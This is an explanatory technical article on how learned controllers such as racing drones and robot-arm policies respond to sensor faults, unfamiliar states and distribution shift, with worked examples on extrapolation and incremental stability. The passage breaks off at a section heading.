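# Distribution shift in learned controllers: how noisy or unfamiliar observations change what a policy does

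## What is a learned controller, and how can its observations go wrong?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. In a learned controller, the rule is a neural network, and training determines what the network does, rather than an engineer's equations. Small networks of this kind fly racing drones, and much larger ones, called vision-language-action models, move robot arms using camera images and a written instruction.

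Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions in training and those in use. It matters for any neural network, but a controller's errors also affect its later inputs. A wrong action moves the system, which changes what the sensors measure next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a strange photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

### The closed loop

At each time step $t$ the system has a state $s_t$, its true condition. The sensors deliver an observation $o_t$, the policy $\pi$ (here, the network) turns the observation into an action $a_t$, and the physics of the system, $f$, produces the next state:

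$$o_t = s_t + n_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The term $n_t$ is the error in the observation, which is zero if the sensors are perfect. A camera image depends on the state much less directly than "state plus error" suggests, but the structure is the same. Because $s_{t+1}$ determines $o_{t+1}$, the chain feeds back into itself, which is why it is called a closed loop.

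Suppose a drone is crossing a hall towards a target, with a pillar halfway. Its state includes the distance it has flown and its sideways offset $y$ from the line through the pillar, positive to the left. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) trained a policy on nearly the same problem, in which a simulated vehicle moves forward at constant speed and the network picks one of five sideways speeds to get it past an obstacle. Passing on either side earned the same reward. The trained policy roughly steered left when $y$ was positive and right when it was negative, and the drone in this example follows the same rule.

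Real drones usually have another stage between the sensors and the policy. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone whose perception system condenses camera images and motion measurements into an estimate of the drone's state. A two-layer network then maps that estimate to commands. The estimate is the network's observation, so any earlier fault, such as one in a lens or a filter, reaches the network as part of $n_t$.

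### Where the policy comes from

Two methods of training matter most here. Behaviour cloning starts from recordings of an expert, say a pilot who has flown past the pillar a few hundred times. Each recorded state $s^*$ comes with the action $a^*$ that the pilot took, and training picks the policy with the smallest average mismatch $\ell$, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write it:

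$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,a^*)}\big[\ell(\pi(s^*), a^*)\big]$$

The average covers only states the pilot visited. If the pilot never came within a metre of the pillar, the objective doesn't constrain what the network does there.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy tries actions, normally in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward $r$. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the expected total $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Swift was rewarded for making progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. Because the policy practises on the results of its own mistakes, it experiences a wider area around the path than a cloned policy does, but only under conditions the simulator produced.

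After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *RoboAda* (2026) tests five robot policies in this frozen condition and tries to recover the success they lose when the physics changes in ways their observations do not show. A policy with fixed weights can still adjust to some extent. *VLRLA* (2026), for example, feeds the record of past actions and rewards back in as extra input without changing the parameters. Some systems do update a policy during use, but Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, point out that this is hard to do reliably in a closed loop because an update alters the actions that follow before its consequences are known. Usually, $\pi$ is a fixed function, so if the drone behaves differently today, the cause lies in what reaches the network, in the machinery that runs it, or in the world it acts on.

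### False readings

An input can be unfamiliar although the drone is in a perfectly ordinary place, because the reading is wrong. The common faults have different mathematical forms:

- Noise is a fresh random error $n_t$ at every step. If it is zero-mean, the average of many readings is close to the truth, but the policy still acts on each reading as it comes.
- Bias is an error that stays constant or changes slowly, $n_t = b$. Averaging leaves it untouched.
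- Delay means that $o_t = s_{t-d}$: the reading is accurate for a moment that has passed. At 28 metres per second, about the top speed of a modern racing drone, a reading 40 milliseconds old is more than a metre out.
- A dead channel delivers nothing, or a constant. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) simulates it by setting parts of the observation to zero at random, which gives combinations that the policy has rarely encountered.

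For stale and missing readings, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends sending each measurement with its age and a flag for whether it is valid. Bias is harder to flag because a false reading can still be in-distribution when taken on its own. If the drone's position sensor is off by 20 centimetres, the network receives a normal reading for a slightly different place. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a related fault that shuffles the values of chosen sensors over time, so each sensor's values keep their usual distribution but the combination no longer makes sense.

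That difference between noise and bias shows up in tests. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) applied both to learned policies for a robot hand, which had been trained with position noise of 1 centimetre (standard deviation). With noise of 3 centimetres, performance on both tasks stayed above 60%. To test bias, the experimenters added an offset that stayed constant throughout each trial. With large offsets, the policy for the syringe task scored lower than one that used only the hand's own joint readings.

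*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes sensor faults on a real drone, the one from Delft University of Technology that beat three human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its control network has three layers of 64 neurons, runs 500 times a second and commands the motors directly. In hard turns the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 times gravity and gave readings so wrong that the position estimate diverged and the drone crashed several times. Electrical interference also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images across ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. The drone could complete the track with half its images corrupted because filters threw out bad measurements before they reached the control network. The network itself had no such protection, because its design assumes perfect state estimates. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation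 Perturbations* (2026) notes that policies designed to know the full state tend to do worse when they receive noisy observations, and looks for the largest change in the observations that still keeps a policy's expected reward above a chosen threshold.

### New states

An observation can also be accurate but come from a place that training never covered. The drone might start from a doorway not used in training, or a gust might push it into a corner behind the pillar. Swift, for instance, was not trained to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots carry on if their drones still work.

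*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) isolates this case for robot arms. It takes a simulated run in which something went wrong, such as a lost grip or a displaced object, replays the recorded actions up to that moment, and then hands control to a policy with the original instruction. The observations are correct and the task is still possible. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of runs from the normal starting position and 48.00% from these disturbed ones. The success rate of another policy, π0.5, fell from 94.17% to 64.40%.

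The benchmark's design partly explains the size of those drops. It keeps only states from which four reference policies, including these two, recovered in 10% to 90% of trials, so it excludes easy recoveries. Recovery rates also depend on whose failures supplied the states. On the benchmark's other platform, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the states taken from their own failed runs, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same states. Selection again explains some of that gap, because the first policy had already failed in those runs, but the gap also fits the idea that whether a state is "new" depends on the particular network and its training.

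### From a false reading to a new state

These two problems are easy to separate on paper, but in a closed loop a false reading tends to produce a new state. Substituting the observation into the loop gives

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \pi(s_t + n_t)\big)$$

so an error that began in the sensor is, one step later, a real difference in where the drone is.

Suppose the drone is 5 centimetres left of the centre line, but a single reading is off by 10 centimetres and places it 5 centimetres to the right. The policy steers right at 1 metre per second, so a tenth of a second later the drone actually is 5 centimetres to the right. Even if every later reading is exact, the drone still passes the pillar on the right, because the policy steers right when it gets a correct reading from this new position.

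Continuing noise can do more harm. In the simulation by de Priester and colleagues, measurement noise of magnitude 0.1 did no harm to vehicles that started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but a vehicle that started on the line alternated between steering left and right and drove into the obstacle. Just before the collision, it was in a position that a vehicle with noise-free measurements would rarely reach, so even a perfect measurement would have been an unusual input.

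This is especially dangerous for a cloned policy, because the expert's recordings may contain no examples of how to recover, and errors can compound. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose inputs include its own previous action. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the network learns to copy the last action. If the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of the next input, and the car keeps braking even though no sensor has failed.

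An extreme state can cause false readings as well as result from them. The Delft drone manoeuvred so violently that its accelerometer went out of range, and most of its image corruption occurred at high acceleration.

### Sorting shifts by what changed

The literature uses "distribution shift" loosely, sometimes for a change in the world and sometimes for its effects on the data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose to sort shifts by their source. They write one step of the loop as a joint probability,

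$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each factor is a component that can change between training and use.

| Component | Factor | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$, the state at the start | It takes off from a doorway that training never included |
| Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | The position sensor acquires a 20 cm bias |
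| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$, with the same trained policy | Engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip |
| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | A heavier battery makes it turn more slowly |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The organisers start to award points only for passing on the left |

If a policy's weights are fixed, the change in the last row affects its score but not how it flies, unless the policy also takes the reward as an input.

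False readings are a shift in observation. New states have no row of their own because they can arise in different ways. An unusual starting point is a shift in the initial state, and a gust that was absent from training is a shift in dynamics. If the drone reaches a strange place through its own earlier mistake, that is a consequence of a shift or simply of imperfect learning. Random error that enters an action after the policy has chosen it also counts as a shift in dynamics. A repainted wall counts as a shift in the initial state, and a moved camera counts as a shift in observation.

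Wibowo and colleagues also show that a shift can leave the distribution of observations unchanged. Suppose a drone starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. If the probability of starting on the left drops to 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, the drone still observes "left" 70% of the time, but every observation is now false. The change can be detected only when the drone acts and the image moves the wrong way.

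Covariate shift, an older term from statistics, is narrower. It means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct output for any given input stays the same. Accurate readings of new states fit this definition, because the correct action for those readings hasn't changed, even though training didn't cover them. A biased sensor doesn't fit, because it changes the correct response to a reading. If the sensor reads 20 centimetres too far to the right, a reading of "10 centimetres to the right" comes from a drone that is actually 10 centimetres to the left. The distinction matters in practice because more demonstrations with an accurate sensor can help a network handle new states, but they can't teach it to correct a bias it has no way to detect.

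### Stability, success and path

A shift can damage three things, and damage to one says little about the others.

Stability, informally, means that the state stays bounded or settles. The drone loses stability if each correction overshoots by more than the last until it crashes. Task success means that the drone reaches its goal, here the target. A stable drone can still fail by settling in the wrong place or flying smoothly into the pillar. Fidelity to the intended path means that the drone stays close to the sequence of states it would have followed from the same start with clean observations in its training conditions. That sequence is given by $s^*_0 = s_0$ and $s^*_{t+1} = f(s^*_t, \pi(s^*_t))$. A drone that passes the pillar on the other side and lands on the target is stable and successful, but it has left its intended path. This may be harmless, but it could be dangerous if someone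 is standing on that side.

Passing an obstacle on the other side also differs in kind from flying a little wide. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the two routes as belonging to different homotopy classes, which means you can't gradually bend one into the other without crossing the obstacle. Each obstacle doubles the number of left-right combinations, so three pillars allow eight. Near the dividing line between two routes, a tiny error can switch the controller from one to the other, even when they are far apart.

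Most robot benchmarks report only the success rate, which can hide differences in how policies behave. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies packed a box with success rates too close to separate (0.54 and 0.48, each with a margin of 0.14), yet one moved the arm 4.6 metres on average and the other 1.7. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) instead held the policy fixed and changed its inputs, then examined only the simulated runs that still succeeded. Sensor noise lowered π0.5's success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks from 98.8% to 93.2%, and its successful runs took 13.6% longer. Under changed camera angles, π0.5 and a second model, VLANeXt, had nearly equal success rates (69.7% and 68.0%), but successful runs lengthened by 22.5% for π0.5 and 4.2% for VLANeXt.

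These measurements show that the way a policy succeeds can change. They tell us less about the route, since they cover duration, distance, jerkiness and gripper movement. If a drone passed the pillar on the wrong side, in a mirror image of its intended path, its duration, distance and jerkiness would be the same.

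## What does a neural network do with an input unlike its training data?

A neural network produces an output for any input, however unfamiliar. If a drone drifts into an unfamiliar corner, or fog covers its camera, its policy still issues a command, even though its output was never corrected on such observations during training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that when networks have many input dimensions, as those that take images do, their outputs move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. Many researchers had expected the outputs to be erratic and often confidently wrong.

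### The best constant guess

That constant was often close to the best guess a network could make if it had to ignore its input. With $N$ training examples, labels $y_i$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures each mismatch, the best guess is

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{c} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

Kang and colleagues call the single output that minimizes average loss over the training data the optimal constant solution. Suppose a car's policy learns from recordings in which the driver keeps the wheels straight 70% of the time and turns them 10 degrees left the other 30%. Under squared error, the average loss for always steering $c$ degrees left is $0.7c^2 + 0.3(10-c)^2$. The loss is 30 for always driving straight, 70 for always steering 10 degrees left, and lowest, at 21, when $c = 3$. The best constant is the mean of the recorded actions, even though the driver never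 steered at that angle.

Other losses give other constants. These are the three that Kang and colleagues tested, applied to the car:

| Loss | What the network outputs | Best constant | For the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One number | The mean label | 3° left |
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each option | The share of each label in the training data | 70% straight, 30% left |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a standard deviation | The mean and spread of all labels | 3° left, with a standard deviation of 4.6° |

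### The evidence

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and gave them shifted inputs. For example, a network trained on photographs received sketches, and one that estimated people's ages received blurred faces. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a second, simpler model to distinguish them from the training inputs. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability that this model gave to the correct answer on the new inputs. It is 0.5 if the model cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

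As the score rose, outputs moved closer to the best constant under all three losses. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger standard deviation on less familiar inputs, which is consistent with outputs moving towards the best constant but not with all outputs shrinking towards zero.

The score measures how easy it is to tell two sets apart, not how hard the new one is for the network. A test set containing only left turns would score high against the car's mixed recordings, yet the network might handle it well. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they think the score worked as intended on their datasets.

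### Why the outputs flatten

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers $\phi_i$, its features, and computes

$$\phi_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i\phi_i + b_i)$$

where $W_i$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $b_i$ is a list of learned constants. The usual name for these constants is bias terms, but they have nothing to do with sensor bias. Only $W_i\phi_i$ depends on the input.

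Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly to the few directions along which the training features lie. Features from an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights produces a weaker signal. Each later layer weakens it further, until the bias terms supply most of the output.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, $W_i\phi_i$ shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of the features lay along the strongest directions of the weights. They also calculated that if the signal vanished at a late layer and left only the bias terms, the networks' output would be close to the optimal constant solution.

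The mathematical evidence is stronger for outputs shrinking than for the exact value they approach. In a simplified deep network, features outside a very narrow set of directions provably lead to small outputs. But the final bias term depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the best constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

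### Exceptions

The pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. When Kang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier this way, its features grew instead of shrinking, and its outputs were farther from the constant than on ordinary digits. The attack may align the features with the weights.

The other exception was impulse noise, which scatters speckles over an image and doesn't require an attacker. Blurring faces moved the age estimates towards the constant, but impulse noise raised them, moving them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they didn't test this. The result is a concern for robots because a faulty camera can also produce speckles. Whether the output reverts to the constant seems to depend on whether the fault resembles something the network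 has learned to respond to.

### What this would mean for a car

These experiments tested single predictions without a closed loop, and Kang and colleagues list imitation learning and multistep decisions among the topics still to study. Applying the results to the car is therefore an inference.

Suppose fog makes every camera image so strange that the policy outputs its best constant, 3 degrees left. At a steady steering angle $\delta$, a car with wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) drives in a circle. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) gives the radius as

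$$R = \frac{L}{\tan\delta}$$

A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres has a turning radius of $R = 2.7/\tan 3^\circ$, or about 52 metres. The formula assumes low speed and negligible tyre slip (*Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, 2026). After 10 metres the car is about 1 metre to the left of a straight course, and after 20 metres it is nearly 4 metres to the left, more than the width of a typical lane. If nothing stops it, it completes a lap every 324 metres. Its position stays bounded, so by that measure the car is stable.

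The policy would steer wrongly even before its output fully reverted to the constant of 3 degrees left. If a left bend requires 10 degrees of steering, an output halfway between the correct angle and the constant is 6.5 degrees, so the car follows a curve with a radius of 24 metres instead of 15 and runs wide. On a straight road, the same half-reverted policy steers 1.5 degrees left when it should go straight.

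The circle also depends on how the engineers prepared the data. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a steering network whose recordings were mostly of driving straight, which would have biased it towards small angles. To correct this, the researchers limited the number of frames they kept from each one-degree range of steering. Limiting the example data in the same way until both labels were equally common would raise the mean to 5 degrees and tighten the circle to 31 metres. Adding as many right turns as left turns would bring the mean to zero, and the car would drive straight through the fog.

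### When outputs grow instead

Networks that take only a few numbers, such as a drone's position and speed, often behave differently. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If such a network has a single input, the graph of its output is a chain of straight segments, and the two end segments continue forever.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along every direction $v$ away from the origin. For large $t$,

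$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \approx \beta_v h$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope set by the direction and the training data. In their experiments with ordinary networks, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs there.

Xu and colleagues showed that the straight continuation is correct if the true relationship is linear and there is enough training data in every direction. If the drone's ideal sideways speed were proportional to its offset, a network trained on both sides of the centre line could still be correct far beyond the offsets it was trained on, but one trained only on the left might be wrong on the right.

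Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared three kinds of network trained to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network kept roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data, which gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. The output of the network with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in large models, also grew in both directions. With sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, the output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are far from 3, the mean of $x^2$ over the training range and the optimal constant solution, so a bounded output doesn't have to revert to the mean.

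Rocha and colleagues expect growth, rather than flattening, in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard size. These properties can't fully explain the difference, because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks without normalisation too, and the theorem by Xu and colleagues holds for any number of inputs. The type of shift probably matters as well. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger and larger, whereas rotating or blurring an image changes its pattern but keeps the pixel values in their usual range.

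In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) give the example of a robot arm whose camera picks up brighter pixels than any in training, causing the network to send extreme voltages to the motors. They proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a finite bound for any input, whereas the output of a network lacking one can grow without limit. Their experiments with networks of ordinary size gave consistent results. However, the bound can be loose, and a command within it can still be wrong.

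A controller's output stops growing once it reaches a limit, and this saturation also changes how noise averages out. Suppose the drone's network was trained on offsets of up to 1 metre and learned to correct at 2 metres per second for each metre of offset. A reading of 6 metres then makes it command 12 metres per second, and if the drone can manage only 5, it flies sideways at full speed. This is reasonable if the drone really is 6 metres off course, but dangerous if the sensor has glitched.

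The last step of many policies is a function called tanh, which keeps the output within the allowed range. According to *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023), common policies of this type typically output actions at their limits when the input is unlike the training data. If the car's policy did this with a maximum steering angle of 30 degrees, the car would circle at a radius of less than 5 metres.

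### Policies that sample

Squared error also causes trouble on familiar inputs when several actions are good. If half the pilots pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the mean action is to fly into it. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes the same problem for driving data with separate options, and adds that the network may instead learn the most common option. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) tested the problem outside the training range, on tasks with two equally likely correct answers. A model that always gave one answer per input got the worst possible score for balance between the two.

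A diffusion policy samples its actions instead of outputting the mean action. It starts from random numbers and, guided by the observation, removes noise step by step until a sequence of actions remains. Different starting numbers can produce different sequences.

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how a diffusion policy responds to unfamiliar images. They trained a robot arm to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position, then put distracting objects and pictures of a cat and a dog in front of it. They scored each resulting motion by its similarity to the demonstrations, with 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a motion halfway between the two nearest ones. Scores stayed close to 1. Given unfamiliar images, the arm repeated one or two of the demonstrated motions almost exactly, whether or not they were useful.

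As Kang et al. also found, very different unfamiliar inputs led to nearly the same output. But here the output was a recorded motion, not an average of several. A car with this kind of policy would drive straight or turn 10 degrees, rather than settle on an average such as 3 degrees. He et al. attribute the replay to training a large network on very few demonstrations, and they expect that policies trained on much more data may behave differently.

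The car can still drive in a circle when the policy samples its steering angle. If the policy drew a new angle many times a second, 0 degrees with probability 0.7 and 10 degrees with probability 0.3, the small turns would add up to a circle with a radius of about 51 metres, almost the same as before. To drive straight or turn properly, the car has to keep following one draw for a while, as it does when the policy outputs a whole sequence of actions at once.

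### When is a constant default safe?

If a network's output reverts to a constant on unfamiliar inputs, its designers can try to make that constant a cautious action. Kang and colleagues did this with an image classifier that could abstain. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining, and the system abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier, which learned only the correct labels, almost never abstained.

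The same scheme could give the car a braking option worth 0 points. With the example data, always going straight scores $0.7 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.5$ on average, so the car brakes by default. But if the driver had gone straight 90% of the time, going straight would score $+0.5$, and the car would keep going straight in the fog. The default changes from braking to going straight when the driver's share of going straight passes 80%. Because real driving is mostly straight, the penalty for a wrong action would have to be higher to make the car brake by default, above 9 points in the 90% case.

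When a pretrained model is finetuned, its default output on unfamiliar inputs may follow the finetuning examples that were unfamiliar to it, rather than the overall average. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, finetuned a pretrained language model on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the training answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. Labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" made that the default instead. Vision-language-action models also build on earlier training, so their default might likewise come from the demonstrations that were least familiar to the original model, but this experiment didn't involve robots.

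Designers can also build a default behavior for unfamiliar inputs into the network's structure. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses a final layer that makes the policy choose almost uniformly at random among all actions when an input is far from the training data. This helps a robot explore while it is still learning, but it could be dangerous in a car on a public road.

Whether a default is safe also depends on the machine and on what its commands mean. Braking suits a slow car on an empty road, but could be disastrous on a railway crossing. Holding the average steering angle takes the car out of its lane, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. If a robot arm's commands are target positions, a constant command moves it to one posture and leaves it there. If they are speeds, a constant command keeps the arm moving until it hits something or reaches the end of its range.

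Even a well-chosen default works only if the input looks unfamiliar to the network, and readings from a biased sensor often don't.

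## How can a controller stay stable and still take a different path?

A drone whose position sensor is off by 20 centimetres can still fly smoothly across a hall and land gently, 20 centimetres from its target. Its controller is stable by most definitions, which limit how far the state can stray or where it ends up. Incremental stability instead limits how far a disturbance can move the state from the path it would otherwise have taken.

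### What the definitions guarantee

A rest point is a state the closed loop stays in once it gets there. It is asymptotically stable if paths that start nearby stay nearby and eventually converge to it. This definition assumes nothing disturbs the loop.

Input-to-state stability allows for a disturbance $u_t$ at every step. If we measure the state from the rest point, so that rest is at zero, the condition is

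$$|s_t| \le \beta(|s_0|, t) + \gamma\big(\max_k |u_k|\big)$$

for every start and every disturbance. The function $\beta$ limits what remains of the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. The function $\gamma$ limits the effect of the disturbance. It is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size, so a drone with small disturbances ends up close to its target.

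Asymptotic stability alone doesn't guarantee this. *Further equivalences and semiglobal versions of integral input to state stability* gives an example with two variables that change continuously:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1(1 - \sin x_2), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + u$$

With no disturbance, both variables shrink to zero. But a constant disturbance of $\pi/2$ can hold $x_2$ at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1. Then $x_1$ stays at its starting value, however large, so no function of the disturbance's size can bound $x_1$.

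To apply these definitions to false readings, we need to express them as disturbances. *TaSIL* (2022), a method for imitation learning, treats the difference between a trained policy's action and the expert's as a disturbance to the expert's closed loop. In the same way, a false reading changes the action by

$$u_t = \pi(s_t + n_t) - \pi(s_t)$$

and this change acts as a disturbance to the loop with clean observations.

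Incremental input-to-state stability compares two paths, $s$ and $\tilde{s}$, each with its own start and its own disturbances. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems, Incremental Stability, Detectability, and Interconnections* states the bound as

$$|s_t - \tilde{s}_t| \le \beta(|s_0 - \tilde{s}_0|, t) + \gamma\big(\max_k |u_k - \tilde{u}_k|\big)$$

Let $\tilde{s}$ be the intended path $s^*$, which has the same start and no disturbance. The first term is then zero, which leaves

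$$|s_t - s^*_t| \le \gamma\big(\max_k |u_k|\big)$$

The disturbed path therefore stays within a fixed distance of the intended one at every step, and that distance shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.

Ordinary input-to-state stability bounds only each path's distance from the target. The gap between two paths can therefore be as large as the sum of those distances, which is bounded by $2\beta(|s_0|, t) + \gamma(\max_k|u_k|)$. This bound is small once both drones are near the target. Halfway across the hall, where the pillar is, it may allow one drone to be far to the left and the other far to the right, however small the disturbance. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses incremental stability because an imitating policy usually has to follow a trajectory rather than return to a fixed point.

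Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give an extreme example in which every path converges to the same reference path. At each step, a path's distance $r$ from the reference halves, while its direction from the reference turns by $r$ radians. Take one path that starts at a distance of 100 and another that starts in the same direction at $100 + \pi$. The second turns half a circle further in the first step, so the distance between the two paths grows from 3.1 to 101.6, even though both get closer to the reference. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) also states that small perturbations can send paths apart in a system that satisfies a strong, exponential form of input-to-state stability.

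The example by Tran and colleagues needs unlimited space, because the turning gets faster with distance. They also proved that a system is incrementally stable in a bounded region if paths can't leave the region, the dynamics are reasonably smooth, and every path converges uniformly to a single bounded path. A controller with only one destination in a closed hall could qualify, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that paths stay close together on the way there.

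*Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) notes that stability and incremental stability are equivalent for linear systems, but that incremental stability is stronger for nonlinear ones. It adds that most design methods at the time guaranteed only stability. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a proof that a learned controller is stable usually doesn't show which path it will take.

Incremental stability doesn't guarantee that the state stays bounded, either. In the system $x_{k+1} = x_k/2 - k/2 - 1$, given by Tran and colleagues, the gap between any two paths halves at every step, but every path goes to minus infinity. A path that starts at 0 when $k = 0$ goes to −1, −2, −3 and so on. This can't happen if the undisturbed system has a rest point at zero. In that case, according to *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012), incremental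 input-to-state stability implies ordinary input-to-state stability, given mild conditions on how distance is measured.

### A rest point that moves

Suppose $x_t$ is the drone's sideways distance from its landing spot in metres, positive to the left, and the policy removes half of the offset it reads at each step. With a sensor bias $b$, the closed loop is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5(x_t + b)$$

With an accurate sensor, the drone starts at 0.8 and moves to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and on towards 0. With $b = 0.2$, it moves from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.05, −0.075 and on towards −0.2. In both cases the distance to the final position halves at every step, so the bias doesn't change how fast the drone converges.

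This loop is linear, so it is also incrementally stable, which limits the gap between the paths but doesn't remove it. The bias changes the action by 0.1 metres per step, and the gap grows to 0.2 metres and no further.

At −0.2 metres, the sensor reads exactly zero, so the readings give no sign of a problem. Stronger corrections don't help, because the rest point is $-b$ whatever fraction of the offset the policy removes, as long as the loop still converges. Stronger corrections do reduce the error caused by a constant wind. If the wind pushes the drone 0.1 metres per step, removing half the offset each step leaves the drone 0.2 metres out, and removing 80% leaves it 0.125 metres out. The sensor also measures the wind's effect correctly, so a controller can be designed to cancel it.

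An error in the network's weights can move the rest point in the same way. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, derived a formula for the shift. Let $\theta^*$ be the best weights for the task, $\theta_{\text{off}}$ the weights after offline training, and $\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{off}} - \theta^*$ the error, which stays fixed during use. The sensitivity $S_k = \partial x_k/\partial\theta$ describes how much a small change in the weights moves the state at step $k$. It evolves as

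$$S_{k+1} = \Phi S_k + \Lambda$$

The matrix $\Phi$ describes how much of a small difference in state survives one step of the closed loop. The matrix $\Lambda$ describes how much a change in the weights alters the next state directly. In a stable loop, old differences fade while the wrong weights keep adding new ones. The two effects balance when $S = \Phi S + \Lambda$, which gives $S = (I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda$ and a shift of

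$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde\theta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

To check this on the drone, we can replace the sensor bias with a learned constant $\theta$ that should be 0 but is 0.2, so that the policy's action is $-0.5(x + \theta)$. Then $\Phi = 0.5$, $\Lambda = -0.5$ and the shift is $-0.1/0.5 = -0.2$ metres, as before. If $\Phi$ were 0.9, so that 90% of each difference remained after each step, the same push of 0.1 metres per step would shift the drone by 1 metre.

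The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small errors near one operating point. It treats $\Phi$ and $\Lambda$ as constant, but both change from step to step during a fast manoeuvre. It also requires every eigenvalue of $\Phi$ to have a magnitude below 1, which Lippi ensures by keeping a conventional controller running alongside the network. The shift is non-zero only if the weight errors change the command in a way that affects the system ($\Lambda\tilde\theta \neq 0$). Networks have far more weights than commands, so some combinations of weight errors cancel out.

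Lippi measures the shift from the path that the best weights would produce. The intended path is the one that the controller's own flawed weights produce with clean observations, so a drone could follow it perfectly and still be off by Lippi's measure.

The bound on the shift also depends on those local assumptions. Lippi trained a network on small movements of a simulated joint, froze it and then tested it on large ones, and the state diverged in 64 of 100 runs. Lippi's explanation is that the initial, bounded shift can carry the system into a region where the linear approximation fails.

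### Two rest points

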